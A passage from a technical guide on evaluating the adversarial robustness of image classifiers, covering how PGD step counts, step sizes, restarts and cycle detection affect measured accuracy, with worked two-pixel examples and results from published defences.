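| Configuration | Steps (k) | Step size (α) | Restarts (r) | Total travel (kα/ε) | Gradient computations per image (k × r) |
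|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, training | 7 | 2/255 | 1 | 1.75 | 7 |
| Mądry and colleagues, testing | 20 | 2/255 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Rice and colleagues, training and testing | 10 | 2/255 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Wong and colleagues, testing | 50 | 2/255 | 10 | 12.5 | 500 |
| Mahdi and colleagues, PGD+ | 40 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.75 | 200 |

Crossing the whole allowed range takes eight steps of 2/255, so seven steps are too few and ten are enough. The steps in PGD-50-10 and PGD+ add up to almost the same distance per restart, but PGD-50-10 takes two and a half times as much computation, mainly because it has twice as many restarts.

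A step count also means little without the budget, because travel depends on both. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, the same as a single run of PGD+, but their budget was 0.3, so the travel was only 1.33. Travel limits how far an attack can move and doesn't measure its success. Steps can cancel one another, so whether 10 or 50 are enough has to be tested by experiment.

### Which setting for which job

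PGD-10 suits monitoring during training because it takes little enough compute to run after every epoch. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an epoch of ten-step adversarial training takes about 550,000 gradient computations, ten per image for the attack and one for the weights. Running PGD-10 on 10,000 images adds at most 100,000. PGD-50-10 could add five million, about nine times as many as the training epoch.

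PGD-10 also works as a first screening, since a network that does badly under it needs no further test. If a new method scores lower under PGD-10 than its rival does under PGD-50-10, a longer attack won't put it ahead. A good score under PGD-10 means only that the network is worth testing with a stronger attack.

PGD-50-10 is suitable for a baseline figure in a published comparison, provided the budget, step size and architecture match those of the earlier result. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli pick the best version of each network by its accuracy under PGD-10 and report its accuracy under PGD-50-10, with a step of ε/4, which is again 2/255. In their tests, the reported accuracy of random-start FGSM training rose from 43.57% to 47.56% when the training attack skipped the projection back into the budget. The two figures varied by only 0.30 and 0.37 points between training runs, so the four-point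 gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

They chose the best version by its accuracy on the test images, as Mahdi and colleagues did. This is better avoided because some of the best version's lead is chance, which inflates the reported accuracy. Rice and colleagues instead chose using 1,000 training images they had held back. Their network reached 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the version they would have picked using the test set.

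## How many steps are enough

A label such as PGD-50 gives the number of steps the attack takes from each starting point. How far the attack moves also depends on the step size α. If α is very small, the attack can still be well inside the perturbation budget after 50 steps. Large steps can make it jump back and forth over an adversarial example without landing on it.

### How far the steps can reach

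Under an ℓ∞ limit, a run of k steps moves a colour value by at most kα. A run from the clean image has to move a value by ε to reach either end of its range. After a random start, a value may begin at −ε when the adversarial example requires +ε, and the distance is then 2ε. The attack can be sure of crossing the allowed range only if

kα ≥ 2ε

or, equivalently, k ≥ 2ε/α. For α = ε/4 this gives the eight steps already mentioned, and for α = ε/10 it gives 20. Carlini and colleagues give the same proportions as general advice: the number of steps should rise with the budget and fall as the step size grows.

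A run that is too short restricts the attack without any warning. With ten steps of ε/10 from a uniformly random start, only about half of the colour values can reach a given limit, because the other half start more than ε away from it. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes kept the perturbation so far inside the limit that the effective budget was well below ε. It instead chooses the step size as if the path were a random walk, in which steps partly cancel. A random walk of k steps of size α covers a distance of about α√k, so under an ℓ2 limit a 100-step attack would need steps of about ε/10, not ε/100, to reach the edge.

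Steps that are too small can make PGD weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which studies cybersecurity classifiers, follows earlier work by the same team in which this happened and reviewers questioned the result. The team then ran PGD for ten steps at five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grew stronger with every increase and beat FGSM from 0.05 upwards. The inputs were tables of measurements, not images, but in both cases the farthest PGD can travel is the number of steps times the step size. The paper recommends α = ε/k, which gives a total travel of exactly ε. That is just enough when PGD starts from the unperturbed input, but a random start may need twice as much.

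### When the steps are too large

Reach alone doesn't guarantee success. Take the two-pixel image from earlier, with the same budget of 0.03, but suppose that its clean margin is 3.205 instead of 2.1. With u₁ and u₂ again in units of 0.01, the margin is

m = 3.205 − u₁ − 0.5u₂ + 0.3u₂²

The lowest margin in the allowed set is about −0.003, at u₁ = 3 and u₂ ≈ 0.83. Adversarial examples exist only where u₂ is between about 0.73 and 0.94 and u₁ is at or very near its limit.

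From the clean image with α = 0.01, PGD moves to (1, 1), then (2, 0), then (3, 1), where the margin is 0.005. The slopes there make the next step raise u₁ and lower u₂, but projection returns u₁ to 3, so the attack lands on (3, 0) and the margin rises to 0.205. At (3, 0) the slope for u₂ points up again, and the next step returns to (3, 1). The attack keeps alternating between these two points, so a thousand steps reach no lower margin than the first three.

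With α = 0.0025, u₂ soon alternates between 0.75 and 1 while u₁ climbs towards its limit. At step 12 the attack is at (3, 1), where the margin is still 0.005, and at step 13 it reaches (3, 0.75), where the margin is about −0.001. A ten-step attack therefore fails on this image. A 50-step attack succeeds if the code checks the label after every step, but fails if it checks only after the last one, because step 50 lands on (3, 1) again.

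| Step size α | u₁ reaches its limit at step | u₂ then alternates between | Lowest margin | First success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.005 | never |
| 0.005 | 6 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.005 | never |
| 0.0025 | 12 | 0.75 and 1 | −0.001 | step 13 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 0.8 and 0.9 | −0.003 | step 30 |

A 20-step attack succeeds here only with a step size of α = 0.0025. Larger steps never land in the narrow band, and the smallest ones don't reach it within 20 steps. Reducing the step size without adding steps can therefore weaken an attack, just as making the steps too large can.

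On real images, the best step size varies. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares six step sizes, from ε down to ε/75, in runs of 150 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. At ε/75, the 150 steps add up to exactly 2ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, ε/10 did best on average. Doldo and colleagues preferred ε/4 for their ℓ∞ experiments but acknowledge that it wasn't the best choice for every network. Both are sensible defaults, but neither is safe enough to be the only step size tested.

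### Cycles in real networks

Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often gets stuck in a loop on full-size networks. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each step depends only on the current perturbation, so an attack that returns to an earlier perturbation will repeat the same steps from there. None of the perturbations in the loop fooled the model the first time, so none will later, and the attack can stop.

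To detect this, Doldo and colleagues compute a hash, a short number that identifies the perturbation, after each step and compare it with the earlier hashes. The guarantee requires a model that always gives the same output for the same input, so it doesn't apply to a network that adds random noise.

The cycles they saw lay on the boundary of the allowed set, and many had only two points. One run on a CIFAR-10 network entered a two-point cycle after 845 steps. In an example of such a cycle, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled at about 0.7. Every entry of a sign vector is +1 or −1, so the similarity equals one minus twice the share of entries that differ. About 15% of the colour values therefore changed direction at every step while the other 85% stayed at their limits, much as u₂ flips and u₁ stays at 3 in the two-pixel example.

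The tests covered twelve networks trained for robustness, with steps of ε/4 and a maximum of 1,000 steps per image. Stopping the attack once it entered a cycle left the measured accuracy of all twelve unchanged and cut the number of steps by up to 96%. On eight of the networks, at least half of the images that the attack never broke had entered a cycle by step 88. Continuing the same attack to 1,000 steps on those images wastes computation, because only a different step size, loss or starting point could change the outcome. On two CIFAR-100 networks, though, the saving was under 2%, because most of the surviving images had not entered a cycle when the run ended.

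In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini advises evaluators to run at least 1,000 steps, since an attack with 10 or 100 can be correct but "requires much more thought and care". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which re-examined a series of published defences, used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. Running 1,000 steps on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take ten million gradient computations, twice the maximum for PGD-50-10. A thousand steps is still a good upper limit, and cycle detection often makes it practical.

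Most successful attacks need far fewer steps. On the twelve robust networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, successful attacks took a median of two or three steps, about as many as on the undefended model mentioned earlier. Three steps of ε/4 from a zero start use at most three quarters of the budget, so these images are misclassified before the perturbation reaches its limit. But they also report that some images took thousands of steps. Nobody can tell in advance which surviving images would need that many, and a difference of one point between two networks may depend on them.

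### Encoders that survive ten steps and fail at 200

On some networks, most failures come late. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked 994 images under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, first with 10 steps and then with 200. Both attacks used step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, with five restarts for each.

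Survival here is the share of correctly classified images on which, after the attack, the true class still outscores the class that came second on the clean image. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 200 reduced survival from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels. Survival fell by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders.

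Ten steps of ε/4 add up to 2.5ε, so the short attack could reach the edge of the allowed set, and lack of reach can't explain the collapse. But the attack had too few steps left to search along the edge.

Survival at ten steps gave no hint of which encoders would collapse. Huang and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between survival at ten steps and the later loss it was −0.006. Another quantity from the same short attack did much better. They call it drift, and for a single image it is

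drift = (D_PGD − D_FGSM) ÷ L

where D_PGD and D_FGSM are the falls in the margin that the many-step and one-step attacks achieve, and L is the fall that the linear approximation predicts. In the two-pixel example, the drift is (3.2 − 1.8) ÷ 4.5, or about 0.31.

Drift is zero when the margin is linear in the pixels, and high drift means that PGD gained a lot by changing direction. On 600 perturbations saved from six encoders, drift tracked the gain from moving sideways to the first gradient almost exactly. When ten steps have already gained a lot this way, 200 steps tend to gain more. The rank correlation between an encoder's median drift at ten steps and its later losses was +0.811, and it was +0.882 on 11 further encoders outside the main analysis.

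When there are many models and little compute, drift can help choose which ones to put through the long attack. If only 11 of the 42 encoders could be tested this way, choosing the 11 with the highest drift would catch 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Choosing the 11 with the highest survival would catch five, about as many as a random draw. The extra measurement takes very little computation. Besides the PGD run itself, it needs only the clean margin, the first gradient and one FGSM step.

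Huang and colleagues did not choose these encoders as adversarially trained defences, and they used tiny budgets because larger ones leave almost nothing to compare. In an ℓ∞ version of the test, ε was 0.375/255, less than half a brightness level, so saving the image with whole-number pixel values would erase the perturbation. At 1/255, median survival was about 6% after ten steps and about 1% after 100. At the leaderboard's ImageNet budget of 4/255, most of these encoders would probably score close to zero even under a short attack.

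### Networks trained on attacks

Extra steps usually change the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks much less, as in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results. Mahdi and colleagues also found only a slight decrease when they ran PGD for more steps against one of their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

Huang and colleagues compared four robust encoders, based on ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and CLIP ViT-L/14, with standard versions of the same architectures. On the robust encoders, every image that survived ten steps also survived 200. This is a weak test of step counts because the robust encoders had so much margin at that small budget that the attack hardly came near the boundary.

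In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet networks on PGD examples and attacked them at a larger perturbation budget, 16/255, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. Going beyond 1,000 steps made little difference for most of the networks. Their best attention-based network was more accurate after 1,000 steps than an adversarially trained ResNet-152 was after 100. The unequal step counts don't undermine this comparison, because their own network faced the longer attack.

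The step at which an image is first misclassified may also be informative. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. He trained one small convolutional network on clean images and two others partly on PGD examples, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. He then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network at ε = 0.1, using 20 steps of size ε/4. The clean-trained network mostly failed at the first step. Failures on the network trained at 0.1 were spread across the run, and the network trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

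Durgule concludes that steps-to-failure separates levels of robustness more clearly than average loss does. The evidence is convincing when he compares the clean-trained network with the two robust ones, but less so when he compares the robust ones with each other. In his separate accuracy test at ε = 0.1, with three restarts, the robust networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%. Roughly 85% and 89% of the images they had classified correctly withstood the attack, so any difference in when failures occur rests on a small minority of images. Their accuracies differ much more at ε = 0.2 (8.35% against 68.24%), but he doesn't present failure times for that budget. The study also covers only one dataset and one small architecture.

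He justifies stopping at 20 steps by noting that the average loss had levelled off. That is weaker evidence than a flat accuracy curve. In the two-pixel example, the attack goes from failing to succeeding when the margin falls from 0.005 to −0.001, a change that would be invisible in an average over thousands of images.

### A defence that was mostly slow to break

The best-known defence evaluated with too few steps is adversarial logit pairing, proposed in 2018. Logits are the scores a classifier gives to each class, and the method adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the scores for a clean image and its adversarial version. Its developers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255 under attacks aimed at a chosen class, compared with 1.5% for the training method of Mądry and colleagues.

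In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the developers' released evaluation code on their released models with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy dropped significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. This reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. An undefended network was just as vulnerable at the same perturbation size, but the attack broke it in fewer steps. In some cases, plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface for the defended network, which is consistent with the attack needing more steps.

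The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps. The developers accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own figures came from different models that they had not released.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) compares a short attack and a long one on the same networks. It covers adversarial logit pairing and two methods from the same proposal that take less computation and need no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images under a single run of each attack.

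| Accuracy under PGD (%) | MNIST, 40 steps of 2.55/255 | MNIST, 200 steps of 50/255 | CIFAR-10, 10 steps of 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 400 steps of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 16.0 | 7.6 |

The budgets were 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so the short attacks can move an image by at most 1.33ε and 1.25ε, less than the 2ε that may be needed after a random start. The long attacks changed both the step size and the step count, so the table can't show how much each one mattered. It does show that a short attack can overstate robustness, since the one on MNIST made logit squeezing look like a fairly strong defence.

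Adversarial training lost only 2.5 points of accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy fell by more than half. The short CIFAR-10 attack had the same step size and step count as the training attack, and the budget was twice the usual one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a network trained on PGD examples will have a flat curve. Mosbach and colleagues also tested a released model trained with adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Going from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255 cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 10.0%, which supports the finding of Engstrom and colleagues on a different dataset.

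### When to stop

No step count suits every network, so the evaluator has to find one for the network under test. A fixed step size reduces the compute needed, because the first ten steps of a 200-step run are identical to a ten-step run from the same start. If the code records the step at which each image is first misclassified, one run of 200 steps also gives the accuracy for every shorter run. This doesn't work when the step size depends on the planned number of steps, as in α = ε/k.

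1. Draw a random sample of test images, say 1,000, and attack them for 100 steps with α = ε/4 and again with α = ε/10.
2. Plot accuracy against the number of steps for each step size.
3. Double the number of steps, and keep doubling until accuracy no longer falls by an amount that matters for the claim. For a claimed lead of one point, a fall of 0.1 is tolerable and a fall of half a point is not.
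4. Compare the images that each step size broke. If the two sets differ noticeably, try a third step size, and count an image as robust only if it survives them all.
5. Use the resulting settings on the full test set.

Carlini and colleagues recommend both the plot and the doubling test. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), doubling the steps from 100 to 200 in all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%, which is a good result. ViT-B/16 would fail the test at every length that Huang and colleagues tried. Its survival rate was about 17% at 50 steps, 8% at 200 and about 6% at 500, where it was still falling.

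A flat curve means that more steps of the same attack won't help, but a different attack still might. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence made of several networks, with a reported accuracy of 48%. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Increasing the number of steps lowered it further, to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, where the curve went flat. Repeating the attack three times lowered accuracy to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original then lowered it to 0%.

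## What restarts add

A restart runs the attack again from a new random point in the allowed set, whereas extra steps continue the same run. If a run has settled into a cycle, more steps won't get it out, but a run from a different starting point may find an adversarial example.

### Combining runs image by image

Under the rule for PGD-k-r, one success in r runs counts as a failure of the model, so averaging accuracy over the runs gives too high a figure. Suppose a classifier gets four images right without an attack, and an evaluator attacks each of them three times:

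| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| B | right | wrong | right | no |
| C | right | right | wrong | no |
| D | right | right | right | yes |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Accuracy averages 67% over the three runs and is 50% in the lowest single run, but the correct figure is 25%. The average estimates accuracy under one run, so averaging over more restarts makes the estimate more precise without making the attack stronger.

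Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues compared the two ways of counting in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They studied image transformers that subtract one attention map (a set of weights on the parts of an image) from another to suppress irrelevant detail. Their main results averaged the attack's success rate over several runs. As a check, they attacked every input again from three random starts. Success rates rose on all four datasets, so averaging had understated how vulnerable the models were. The ranking stayed the same, with the subtracting models still more vulnerable than ordinary ones to small perturbations. However, when two defences are only a point apart, a stronger attack can reverse their order, as AutoAttack did in Pan and Yao's results.

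Software can also combine restarts incorrectly. The SecML-Torch tutorial runs PGD three times and offers a function that keeps the result with the highest cross-entropy for each image. As explained earlier, this can discard a successful attack. The problem doesn't show in the tutorial because its network falls to 0% accuracy in a single run. The tutorial's separate metric for robust accuracy across runs is safer.

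### How the chance of success grows

Let p be the probability that one run from a random start fools the model on a particular image. A run fails with probability 1 − p, and r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^r. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^r

If each restart independently has probability p of breaking an image, then n restarts have probability 1 − (1 − p)^n of breaking it at least once. Ten restarts therefore have at least a 95% chance of success only if p is at least 0.26. If p is 0.01, reaching 95% takes 299 restarts. The formula assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Repeated attacks on a randomised model raise a separate problem.

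The two-pixel image with a clean margin of 3.205 shows where p comes from. Its adversarial examples lie in a narrow band, with u₂ between about 0.73 and 0.94 and u₁ at or very near its limit of 3. A run from the clean image with a step size of 0.01 (one unit of u) always misses this band. A random start shifts all the values that u₂ can take. If u₂ begins at −1.2, it moves to −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, then alternates between 0.8 and 1.8. The attack succeeds as soon as u₂ is at 0.8 while u₁ is at its limit.

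The band is about 0.21 units wide and the possible values of u₂ are one unit apart, so a uniform random start succeeds with probability about 0.21. At least one of ten restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.79^10, or about 0.91.

Going from 10 steps to 50 does not raise the chance of success, because wherever the run starts, u₁ reaches its limit within six steps, and by step seven the attack has tried both values that u₂ alternates between. Five runs of ten steps use the same compute as one run of 50 but raise the chance of success from 0.21 to 0.69.

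These figures apply when the code tests the label after every step. In a successful run, u₂ is inside the band only at every other step. Code that tests only the last point therefore misses half of the successes, and the probabilities drop to about 0.11 for one run and 0.67 for ten.

### Why later restarts find less

Using the success rate of one run over the whole test set as p in the formula overstates the gain from restarts, because p differs between images. Suppose that one run breaks 10% of images on average. If every image has p = 0.1, ten runs leave about 35% of them unbroken. If a fifth of the images have p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0, ten runs leave about 80% unbroken. The early runs break the easy images, so later runs are increasingly left with images on which the attack seldom or never works.

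Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, published accuracy after each restart for a CIFAR-10 network. They trained it with logit squeezing, the penalty on large scores described earlier, and added random noise to the training images. Its clean accuracy was 90.49%. They attacked it at 8/255 using the cross-entropy loss, with these results:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
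|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 52.30 | 50.84 | 50.43 | 50.24 | 50.21 | 50.13 | 50.04 | 49.86 | 49.86 |

The first run broke 42% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The second run lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the next seven together lowered it by one more. If every run had independently had a 42% chance of breaking each of those images, accuracy would have fallen to about 30% after two runs and below 1% after nine.

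### Why a plateau is not proof

Shafahi and colleagues presented this levelling-off as evidence that their network wasn't merely hard to attack. But they also ran longer attacks on the same network, using the margin loss, and accuracy kept falling:

| Steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49.73 | 45.33 | 42.36 | 41.58 | 40.94 |

The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 40.94%, nine points below the restart plateau. Every restart used the same loss, step size and number of steps, so they all had the same weaknesses. A single 20-step run on the margin loss lowered accuracy slightly more than nine runs on cross-entropy did.

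The lower figure also reverses the comparison with adversarial training. At 20 steps, the squeezed network led the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues by about six points on cross-entropy and three on the margin loss. Shafahi and colleagues concede that their network is the less robust of the two under the longer attacks. They still call the effect of the extra steps slight, which is hard to accept for a fall of nearly nine points.

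A plateau after nine runs doesn't rule out gains from more restarts of the same kind. An image that each run has a 1% chance of breaking survives nine runs 91% of the time. The expected number of newly broken images can't rise from one run to the next, so the recent rate gives a rough upper limit on the gains from further runs. The last five runs lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.076 points each. At that rate, another hundred would lower it by 7.6 points, though the true drop would probably be smaller because the rate tends to fall.

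### Evidence from logit pairing and pretraining

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that pairing clean images alone was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Mosbach and colleagues conclude from the experiments described earlier that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find by damaging the loss surface, but do not make the networks robust. They also find that adversarial logit pairing adds little to adversarial training.

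One recommendation is to search PGD's settings exhaustively and use many random restarts. On a rough loss surface, runs from different starts tend to end in different places, so a single run can have a small but nonzero chance of finding an adversarial example for a given image. Restarts can then find one that a single run misses.

Shafahi and colleagues looked for roughness in their squeezed network by plotting the loss around eight test images along two random directions, and saw none. This is weak evidence, because an attack doesn't move in random directions. Their further plots show that the loss hardly changes along a random direction but changes a lot along the adversarial one.

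Restarts can also lower the accuracy of a network trained on PGD examples. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained a large network adversarially on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size, then for five more epochs on CIFAR-10. The training attack had ten steps, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. The network's accuracy was 57.4% against a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training without the ImageNet stage. With 100 steps and no restarts, accuracy fell only to 57.2%.

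Marius Mosbach then evaluated the network independently, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. A number of images had therefore still been vulnerable even though accuracy had levelled off as steps increased. An image with p = 0.001 has a 1% chance of failing in ten runs but a 63% chance in 1,000. Many of the newly broken images may therefore have had a very small p.

The size of the drop is uncertain, because Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about three points, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't report the accuracy on those images under a single run. The result also doesn't show that restarts use compute more efficiently than steps do. On an image that survived, the attack computed 100,000 gradients, a thousand times as many as the 100-step run.

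Hendrycks and colleagues point out that 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the rival's 45.8%. The unequal attacks put their own network at a disadvantage, since giving the rival the same 1,000 restarts on the same images could only lower its score. Sampling error aside, the advantage of pretraining therefore looks real.

### Better starts than random ones

Ten uniform random starts have almost the same class scores, so they may all lead PGD to the same wrong class. To see why, take the linear approximation and suppose that a class score has an equally steep slope for each of the image's 3,072 colour values. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score changes it by 3,072 times the slope times ε. In a uniform random perturbation most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is only 32 times the slope times ε, about 1% as large.

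An untargeted attack on the margin loss can keep raising the score of a class that cannot overtake the true class. Suppose that, for one image, class B scores 1 point below the true class and class C scores 4 points below it. Within the perturbation budget, an attack could reduce B's gap by at most 0.8 points and C's by at most 4.5. The untargeted attack keeps raising B as long as C scores lower than B, so almost every random start fails, although an attack aimed at C would succeed.

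Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, deal with this by giving each restart its own target. If z_y is the true class's score and z_t the target's, a run maximises

z_t − z_y

and the next run takes another class as t. Nine such runs are enough for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 999, so an evaluator with limited compute has to restrict the targets, usually to the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. This can leave out the one class that the attack could have reached.

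Tashiro and colleagues (2020) vary the starting points instead, choosing them so that the model's outputs differ. Before each run they draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, which gives a vector w. They then take a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores z:

δ ← Π(δ + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · z(x + δ))))

Here η is the step size and Π is the same projection and clipping as in ordinary PGD. One draw of w might raise the cat and ship scores, while another raises the dog score and lowers the ship score. The ordinary attack starts from the point the preliminary steps reach. Because these steps follow gradients, their effects on the scores add up across pixels instead of mostly cancelling. The steps require extra gradient computations, which an evaluator should count when comparing this method with plain restarts.

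Targeting helps when the attack moves toward the wrong class, and diverse starts help when reaching the right class depends on where the run begins, so the two methods can complement each other. Neither can help if the gradients are uninformative.

### Dividing a fixed number of gradient computations

An evaluator limited to 500 gradient computations per image could use them for one run of 500 steps, five runs of 100 or ten runs of 50. The two-pixel image shows how much the best division depends on step size. Each row below uses 50 gradient computations, with a uniform random start and a label test after every step.

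| Step size α | Runs × steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 × 50 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10 | 0.69 |
| 0.0025 | 2 × 25 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1 × 50 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10 | 0.27 |

When the steps are large, each run soon begins to cycle, so restarts use compute better than longer runs do. With the smallest steps, most runs can't reach the limit in ten steps, so splitting the 50 steps into five runs weakens the attack. The best of these settings uses steps small enough to have a good chance of landing in the band, runs just long enough to reach it, and one restart.

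Zoran and colleagues ran the targeted ImageNet attack described earlier on three real networks trained on 30-step PGD examples. They used a step size of 1/255 and several restarts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the runs combined image by image.

| Network | 10 runs × 100 steps | 1 run × 1,000 steps | 100 runs × 100 steps | 10 runs × 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 39.37 | 37.41 | 39.15 | 36.51 |
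| Feature-denoising network | 44.68 | 43.57 | 44.68 | 41.91 |
| Attention network | 47.27 | 46.74 | 47.09 | 46.09 |
| Gradient computations per surviving image | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For the same compute, runs of 1,000 steps gave lower accuracy than runs of 100 steps on all three networks, by between half a point and nearly three points. The shorter runs could move far enough, since 100 steps of 1/255 can cross the allowed range three times, but they hadn't converged. Increasing their number from ten to a hundred lowered accuracy by at most a quarter of a point. Restarts still helped with 1,000 steps, where the first ten runs lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

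Changing how the attack takes steps lowered accuracy more than adding steps or restarts did. Gowal and colleagues had observed that Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step according to its recent gradients, can outperform sign steps in targeted attacks. Following this, Zoran and colleagues also tried 250 steps with Adam, which reduced the feature-denoising network's accuracy to 32.99%. A hundred runs of 1,000 ordinary steps had left it at 41.37%, using 400 times as many gradient computations.

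It makes sense to make each run long enough first, then use the remaining gradient computations for restarts. If the doubling test shows that accuracy has stopped falling by 100 steps, 500 gradient computations allow five runs. If it has stopped by 50 steps, they allow ten, as in PGD-50-10. If accuracy is still falling at 500 steps, a single long run is better, and the evaluator should report that the attack hadn't converged.

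The runs can use different losses, step sizes and target classes. For example, five runs could include one on cross-entropy and one on the margin loss with a step size of ε/4, another on the margin loss with ε/10, and two aimed at the strongest wrong classes. An image that survives all five has been tested with several kinds of search, whereas five runs with the same settings can all miss the same adversarial examples. Each later run needs to attack only the images that have survived so far, which leaves more compute for the harder images.

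Tuning an attack with a single run saves compute, but the settings that do best in one run may not do best over many. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) tuned each attack in its comparison with one random start, then kept the same settings for experiments with more restarts. Suppose that with one step size, every run breaks the same 60% of images, while with another, each run has a 50% chance of breaking each image. The first breaks more images in one run, but after ten runs it has still broken only 60%, while the second has broken about 99.9%. A pilot test on 1,000 images should therefore compare settings using the number of restarts planned for the full evaluation.

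## Why the perturbation must be applied to the image

Extra steps, restarts and losses make PGD search a set of perturbations more thoroughly, but they don't help if the code searches the wrong set. If an experimenter adds the perturbation to the output of a hidden layer instead of to the pixels, the same loop still runs without an error, but the percentage it returns isn't robust accuracy and can be well above or below it.

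### The set that an image attack can reach

We can split the classifier f at some layer into an encoder g, which turns the image into hidden activations, and a head h, which turns those activations into class scores, so f(x) = h(g(x)). Let B(x, ε) be the set of all images within ε of x. As the attacker moves the image within B(x, ε), the activations move within the reachable set, g(B(x, ε)). The classifier is robust on x exactly when the head picks the right class at every point of that set.

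A latent test starts from the clean activations g(x) and allows any perturbation of them up to a radius r. It therefore examines the head on the ball B(g(x), r). Passing this test guarantees robustness on the image if

g(B(x, ε)) ⊆ B(g(x), r)

that is, if the ball contains the whole reachable set. If the ball leaves out even one reachable point, the head may err there without the test finding it. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the head may have erred at activations that no allowed image produces.

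A two-pixel example shows both problems. Suppose the encoder is g = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 0.1. The image budget is 0.03 under the ℓ2 norm, and the latent test uses r = 0.05. The reachable set is an ellipse that extends 0.3 from g(x) along the first latent axis and 0.003 along the second. The table compares two heads, each with one straight decision boundary perpendicular to a latent axis.

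| Position of the boundary | Distance in latent space | Latent test, r = 0.05 | Image change needed | Image test, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the first axis | 0.2 | passes | 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 | fails |
| On the second axis | 0.02 | fails | 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 | passes |

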